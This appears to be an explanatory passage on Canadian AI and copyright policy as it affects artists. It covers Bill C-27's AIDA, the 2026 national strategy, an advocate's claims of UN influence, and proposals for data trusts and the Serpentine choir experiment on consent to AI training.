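ISED published its report on the consultation on 11 February 2025, more than a year after the deadline. Khan (2025) reported sharply divided views in *Feds release report on stakeholder concerns regarding copyright and generative AI policies*.

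### Bill C-27 and the arts

The bill before Parliament was Bill C-27, which the government had introduced in June 2022. Most of it dealt with privacy, but its third part was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which would have been Canada's first general law on AI. *La Loi sur l’intelligence artificielle et les données (LIAD)*, a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that AIDA would have set common national requirements for designing, developing and using AI systems in trade between provinces or countries, and banned certain conduct.

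The main duties applied to "high-impact" systems. If the government had put software for ranking job applicants in this category, its developer would have had to assess how it might harm applicants, reduce the risks and keep records of both. An employer who used the software in a way the developer had not intended could have been liable for the consequences. An AI and Data Commissioner would have coordinated enforcement.

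AIDA left much of the detail to later regulations. Officials told the Advisory Council in February 2023 that consultations on the first set would take about two years after the bill passed. Some members thought this was too long. Members also asked whether AIDA would cover harm to communities and the environment as well as to individuals, and officials said they were considering it.

AIDA would not have settled the question many artists cared about most, whether a company may train an image generator on an illustrator's work without asking. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, an ISED official told members of Parliament that AIDA was a general law and that the Copyright Act was the most effective way to ensure fair compensation for creators.

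Goddard commented on the bill, but little of what she or the Alliance wrote about it seems to survive. The Alliance published a French post whose title translates as "AI and Data Act (C-27): implications for the arts, part 1". The post is listed next to the one about the copyright toolkit on the Alliance's website, so it probably dates from around autumn 2023. Its text no longer appears to be online, and there is no sign of a second part. The title shows that the Alliance thought the bill mattered to artists, but not what changes it wanted.

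In summer 2023, Goddard sent the petition's supporters a link to a post on her Medium blog. By her description, the post was about commitments that large technology companies had made and what they could mean for the arts, not about AIDA.

Goddard's 2018 conference report called for a right to an explanation when an algorithm puts someone's human rights at stake. Bill C-27 included a duty to explain automated decisions in its privacy part but not in AIDA, and members of the Advisory Council asked why. It is not known whether she was among them or thought the privacy part was enough.

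Blair Attard-Frost, another critic of AIDA, told Parliament in *Brief on Generative AI Systems* that the act had five significant gaps in how it dealt with generative AI's effects on artists and creators, and recommended changes to address them. Attard-Frost was a doctoral researcher who had studied Canadian AI governance since 2019 and had worked in government and the technology industry.

The CDCE, an arts organisation, proposed legal wording for the bill, including a wider definition of harm, in its *Amendments proposal To Bill C-27* (2024). AIDA as first drafted covered physical and psychological harm to an individual, damage to property and economic loss. The CDCE's French version of the proposal also covers harm to reputation. This could matter, for example, to a singer whose voice someone imitates in an offensive song, since the song might damage her reputation without reducing her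 sales.

Both critics rejected ISED's neat division between AIDA and copyright. The CDCE agreed that the Copyright Act was an important tool but thought it could not protect artists alone. It built its proposals on amendments that the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) had sent to the committee studying the bill, and said that all its members agreed on them. This gave the committee specific wording to accept or reject, which a petition with general guidelines could not do.

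The CDCE (2024), a coalition of more than 50 organisations, testified in February 2024, when the bill was 20 months old. It said the hearing was the cultural sector's first opportunity to comment on the bill. If a coalition of that size had to wait so long, Goddard had good reason to complain that lawmakers were leaving artists out.

The committee never finished the job. The Liberal government prorogued Parliament in January 2025, which ended the session, and Bill C-27 died with it.

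### Canadian policy in 2026

Since then, artists have made more progress on the representation the petition asked for than on the equity. They now have a federal advisory council on AI and culture, but the rules on payment for training data are still in dispute.

The government's main effort after AIDA was a new national strategy. The government set up a task force and opened a public consultation in September 2025, then launched the strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. According to ISED, the strategy's goals include faster adoption of AI, strong Canadian companies and computing infrastructure under Canadian control. In October the prime minister, Mark Carney, added a National Council on Artificial Intelligence to advise on the strategy. The council's remit includes making AI safer and protecting democracy.

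The Alliance's only known part in the 2025 consultation was its research partnership with the Cultural Policy Hub, whose submission covered access to data, regulation and training. Neither Goddard nor the Alliance is known to have made a submission under their own name.

CDEC's *Des demandes pour une IA canadienne au service de notre souveraineté culturelle* (2026) mentions a five-year, $50 million programme to help Canadian creators use AI. The programme will help artists who want to work with the technology, but it does not compensate those whose work has already been used to train it.

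The House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage dealt with that problem more directly in *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on the Creative Industries*, published in April 2026. Its first recommendation, in the French edition, is to protect artists through the principles of authorisation, remuneration and transparency. The committee wants AI developers to disclose where their training data comes from, so that artists can authorise and license the use of their work. Without disclosure, a painter may never learn that a company has used her pictures, and so cannot ask to be paid. The committee also wants the Copyright Act to extend to AI-generated content.

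CDEC says it gave evidence to this study on 6 October 2025 (CDEC, 2025). It is less clear whether Goddard or the Alliance took part. Neither the Alliance's list of achievements nor Goddard's petition updates mention the study, but those were mostly written before it began.

The government does not have to follow the committee's advice. At a national summit on AI and culture in Banff in March 2026, Marc Miller, the culture minister, had said that he did not intend to reopen the Copyright Act. He also called it essential for rights holders to be paid when others use their work. CDEC (2026) told the House industry committee in June that this was encouraging but not clear or firm enough.

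Artists' groups have good reason to want parts of the Act left unchanged. They fear a new version could include an exception for text and data mining, which would let companies copy protected works to train AI without permission. In July, after the strategy came out, CDEC was still asking the government for a firm public promise not to add such an exception.

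## Social justice, sustainable development and a fair share for artists

Goddard treats payment for artists as part of a wider problem, the unequal distribution of AI's benefits. A company can train an image generator on an illustrator's drawings, or build a crop forecast from records of a farmer's fields. The illustrator and the farmer may get no share of the profits and no say in how the company uses their material. Goddard judges AI against the Sustainable Development Goals, but usually doesn't match her proposals to particular goals.

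Goddard thinks people could lose their culture, among other things. The first Art-Laws symposium aimed to prevent what the AI Impact Alliance called "gendered cultural erasure". A music generator trained mostly on men's songs, for example, will tend to produce more songs like them. The programme also included Patricia Adjei, an Indigenous Australian lawyer, speaking on Indigenous cultural rights and AI-generated art. Adjei's subject points to the opposite danger, that a system will copy a community's culture without permission. Adding more Indigenous recordings to the training data might correct the first problem but make the second worse, so communities also need control over what developers collect.

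The January 2025 symposium also covered environmental impact. Its topics included what generative AI could mean for reviving Indigenous languages and how artists could practise "digital sobriety", or limiting their use of digital technology. The announcement included no estimate of the energy involved, and without one an artist can't tell whether a project justifies its environmental impact.

### The recommendations on gender and the environment

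*Gender Equality and the Environment in Digital Economies* (Goddard, Fournier-Tombs et al., 2023), a policy brief hosted on the UN's sustainable development website, is the fullest statement of these ideas. It discusses AI in farming, fishing, energy and mining. Goddard's seven co-authors included Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who worked at the United Nations University, and Blair Attard-Frost, the critic of AIDA. The brief came out of a workshop on 16 November 2022, part of Goddard's conference series, AI on a Social Mission. Her Startupfest biography says that she initiated and chaired an international expert group on the subject in 2021 and 2022, so she, rather than the UN, convened it.

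The brief argues that data about natural resources is becoming a source of power, as land has long been. By its figures, 60% to 80% of women in Africa produce food, but only 10% to 20% own the land they farm. AI could repeat this pattern through ordinary surveys. If officials record only the husband as a household's farmer, investors will plan farming software for men, even where women grow much of the food. Designers can create a similar barrier by putting shared equipment far from women's homes.

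Most of the 11 recommendations concern who owns data and who makes decisions:

- Governments should question definitions such as "farmer", and report on gender gaps in decision-making and ownership wherever people develop or use AI.
- Working groups from several ministries and disciplines should study AI's effects on women and set concrete targets.
- Developers should follow Indigenous protocols for AI and data, from choosing a team to assessing a system's impact. The protocols would differ between Indigenous groups.
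- Women should have better access to the technology that collects data, and own more of the data about natural resources.
- Civil society organisations should get more support and better access to AI. The public should get accessible training and independent opportunities to take part in decisions.
- Researchers should look for new business models for sharing data, including trusts with a social purpose.

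The other two call for a multidisciplinary approach to design and for a broader assessment of AI's environmental, social and governance effects.

Goddard and colleagues give few details of what all this would cost, but they do say where some of the money could come from. They complain that the Canadian government funds a largely male technology industry while giving nothing to civil society organisations, where most workers are women. The Alliance is one of these organisations, so it stands to gain from such funding. The brief is more critical of the arts than much of Goddard's other work. Goddard and colleagues warn that art can entrench gender inequality in AI if artists do not follow best practices, and they cite research on how films have portrayed the field.

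### What "United Nations expert" means

Startupfest calls Goddard a "United Nations expert on AI policy and governance", and the Scottish AI Alliance's podcast page *AI, Art, and Values* uses almost the same words. In news reports, "UN expert" often means a special rapporteur, whom the Human Rights Council appoints to investigate a subject over several years, but Goddard's known role was much smaller.

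Her D-Word profile lists two UN expert groups, one on public institutions and the impact of new technologies, and one on a "socially just transition" to sustainable development. *Socially just transition towards sustainable development*, a page from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), confirms the second. More than 80 experts met online from 4 to 7 August 2020, and the page lists Goddard's contribution, a set of recommendations on making AI a tool for social development. Two University of Sussex academics also took part, according to *SPRU experts give recommendations to UN DESA on role of digital technologies* (Sheridan, 2020).

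"Expert" here means someone invited to contribute to a four-day meeting, not an official post. The invitation still shows that UN staff thought she had something useful to say. The profile appears to be the only source for her membership of the group on public institutions, which may have been a similar meeting.

### The claim of influence on UN policy

The Alliance says that Art Impact AI led to "UN policies highlighting the role of art in digital governance", but elsewhere on the same web page it says that Goddard's work "contributed to" international policies. Startupfest's biography of her says that the programme's recommendations "led to" such policies. The D-Word profile, which is the most detailed, says that her report on Art Impact AI resulted in her work with UN DESA and in recommendations that stressed the importance of the arts.

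UN DESA intended the August meeting to inform a report by the UN Secretary-General, which came out that November. The report, *Socially just transition towards sustainable development* (2020), mentions the arts in only one of its 65 paragraphs. Paragraph 60 proposes fellowships that would let people working in "science, technology, engineering, arts and mathematics" contribute to policymaking, but the next sentence refers to the same fields without the arts. Deborah Stine, another participant in the August meeting, had proposed an international fellowship programme of this kind, so she probably influenced the passage more than Goddard did.

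The report does not recommend using art to involve the public, and its final recommendations leave out the arts. It also does not name Goddard or Art Impact AI, but that proves little on its own, because a UN report can use an idea without crediting the person who suggested it.

The report gives more support to Goddard's case for civil society. It says governments should work with civil society organisations and marginalised groups to get more people online, and that the design of laws on digital technology should be inclusive and participative. It also warns that digital technology could dilute Indigenous cultures. These points match her views, but many of the other experts probably shared them.

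The Alliance does not name the policies it refers to. They might include the August meeting's report or a resolution of the UN's Economic and Social Council, which UN DESA's *Socially just transition towards sustainable development* (2021) lists under the same theme.

Other parts of the UN have since given culture a larger place in AI policy. In September 2025, an independent expert group set up by UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, published recommendations on AI and culture, which NEMO's *Expert report explores how AI is transforming culture* describes. A UN report on cultural rights from the same year has a section on putting creativity "at the heart of artificial intelligence policy". Goddard had been arguing for something similar since 2019, but neither document has a known link to her.

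### From fishing data to artists' work

Goddard's economic proposal for artists developed partly from her work on fisheries. In 2022 she wrote a French-language feasibility study for a data trust covering the Saint Lawrence River. In a data trust, a trustee manages data on behalf of the people it comes from, under rules they have agreed to. The 2023 brief argues that such a trust can bring together people with opposing interests if they share a goal and the conditions for access are clear. For instance, a fishing crew might refuse to show competitors where it makes its best catches but let biologists use the same records to estimate fish stocks.

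In 2024 the Alliance planned to study whether artists could use data trusts together with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An ordinary text or image generator relies on patterns it learned in training. A RAG system also searches a separate collection when someone makes a request, and passes what it finds to the model. The Alliance wanted to know whether combining data trusts with RAG could protect artists' consent, reduce bias and support profit-sharing.

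The Alliance described this as research to be done and did not publish a detailed design with the plan. A system of this kind could work as follows:

1. Artists place digital copies of their work with the trust and set conditions. An illustrator might allow use in schools but not in advertising.
2. The trustee licenses the collection to a company that runs a generative system.
3. When a user makes a request, the system searches the collection for relevant works whose conditions allow that use.
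4. The model uses those works to produce its answer.
5. The system logs which works it retrieved. The company pays the trust, which divides the money among the artists.

An artist who changes her mind can also withdraw a picture from the collection, after which the system can no longer retrieve it. It is much harder to remove a picture's influence from a model already trained on it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company pays 10 cents per request and users make 50,000 requests in a month. The trust receives $5,000 and keeps $1,000 for its running costs. If each request retrieves four works, the remaining $4,000 is divided among 200,000 retrievals, at 2 cents each. An illustrator whose pictures are retrieved 3,000 times earns $60, while artists whose work is never retrieved earn nothing.

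The trust could instead divide the $4,000 equally, which would give each member $10 if there were 400 members. Equal shares would support artists whose style or language few users ask for, whom payment by use rewards less, and so may suit Goddard's aim of protecting cultural diversity. A retrieval is also only a rough measure of a work's value, because the model might barely use a picture that the system has found. At these prices, neither method would pay an artist enough to make up for one lost commission.

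The main weakness is that the model must be trained to write or draw before it can make anything from the retrieved works, usually on an enormous collection of other people's work. If a developer trained it on an illustrator's pictures without asking, the model may be able to imitate her style without retrieving anything from the trust. The log would then record no use, and she would get no payment. RAG can therefore help to pay for new uses of a work, but it does nothing about earlier copying. A company that already has a capable model may also see little reason to pay for the trust's collection, unless the law requires it or the trust has something the company cannot get elsewhere.

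In *Building Sustainable Data Ecosystems for Generative AI*, a policy brief from London, Aplin, Arisi and Delacroix (2026) support the collective part of the idea. They argue that individual opt-outs from training cannot correct the imbalance of power between artists and AI companies. An artist would have to find every copy of her work online, use a different opt-out system on each site and pay to enforce her choice. They want the British government to test data trusts or cooperatives in particular sectors and to support collective bargaining. Delacroix helped to develop the theory of data trusts, so her support for a trial is not surprising.

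### The Serpentine choir experiment

The Serpentine, a London gallery, has tested part of this approach with singers. Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, the artists behind Spawning, wrote a songbook for 15 British community choirs. They recorded the choirs to train AI models, which they used in an exhibition, *The Call*, in autumn 2024. The choirs knew from the start what the recordings were for.

A team of curators, lawyers and an independent "data steward" mediated between the singers and anyone who might use the recordings. The steward explained the project in online meetings and then asked the singers what they wanted. *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice*, by Ding, Jäger and colleagues, reports a survey with more than 100 responses. Only 4% of respondents were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model for the exhibition, but over 25% were uncomfortable with people outside the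 project doing so. A single yes-or-no question about AI training would not have shown this difference. Over 92% were interested in credit for their choir, compared with 34% for individual credit.

The singers then used Pol.is, the opinion website that Goddard used for her exhibition's guest book, to vote on possible uses of the recordings. They split into three groups, one fairly open to sharing and two opposed to public release and commercial use. Even so, 90% agreed to share the recordings with users who followed the licence. About 80% were interested in non-commercial sharing if users credited the choirs and shared their own results under the same terms. Ding and colleagues recommended a licence along those lines.

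Only 37 people voted, although hundreds of singers had taken part in the recordings. Even when a trust gives everyone a vote, a small, interested minority can end up choosing the rules. Jennifer Ding was also the project's data steward, so the paper partly assesses her own work.

The legal work was also complicated, because the lawyers had to build collective control out of rights that belong to individuals. One agreement used the singers' rights as performers to set terms for permitted uses, security, credit and payment. Soloists needed a second document to authorise the intermediary to exercise their data protection rights, because a recognisable voice is personal data. A Serpentine company would sign and enforce the contracts. Future Art Ecosystems' *Pioneering a Trusted Data Intermediary for AI Model Training*, the Serpentine's own project page, acknowledges difficulties with both shared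 decisions and legal constraints, and the title of its white paper puts "trust" in quotation marks.

The experiment dealt with consent to training and did not test retrieval or payment for each use. Its results may not carry over easily to professional artists. Members of a community choir do not usually sing for a living, so they can choose non-commercial use without losing income. In the invented example above, that choice would have left the artists with no income if the company was running a commercial service. Freelance illustrators might vote the other way, or split between those who need the money and those who want no part in AI. The Serpentine also had research funding, a data steward and two legal firms to serve 15 choirs. An artists' trust with $1,000 a month for running costs could not pay for anything similar.
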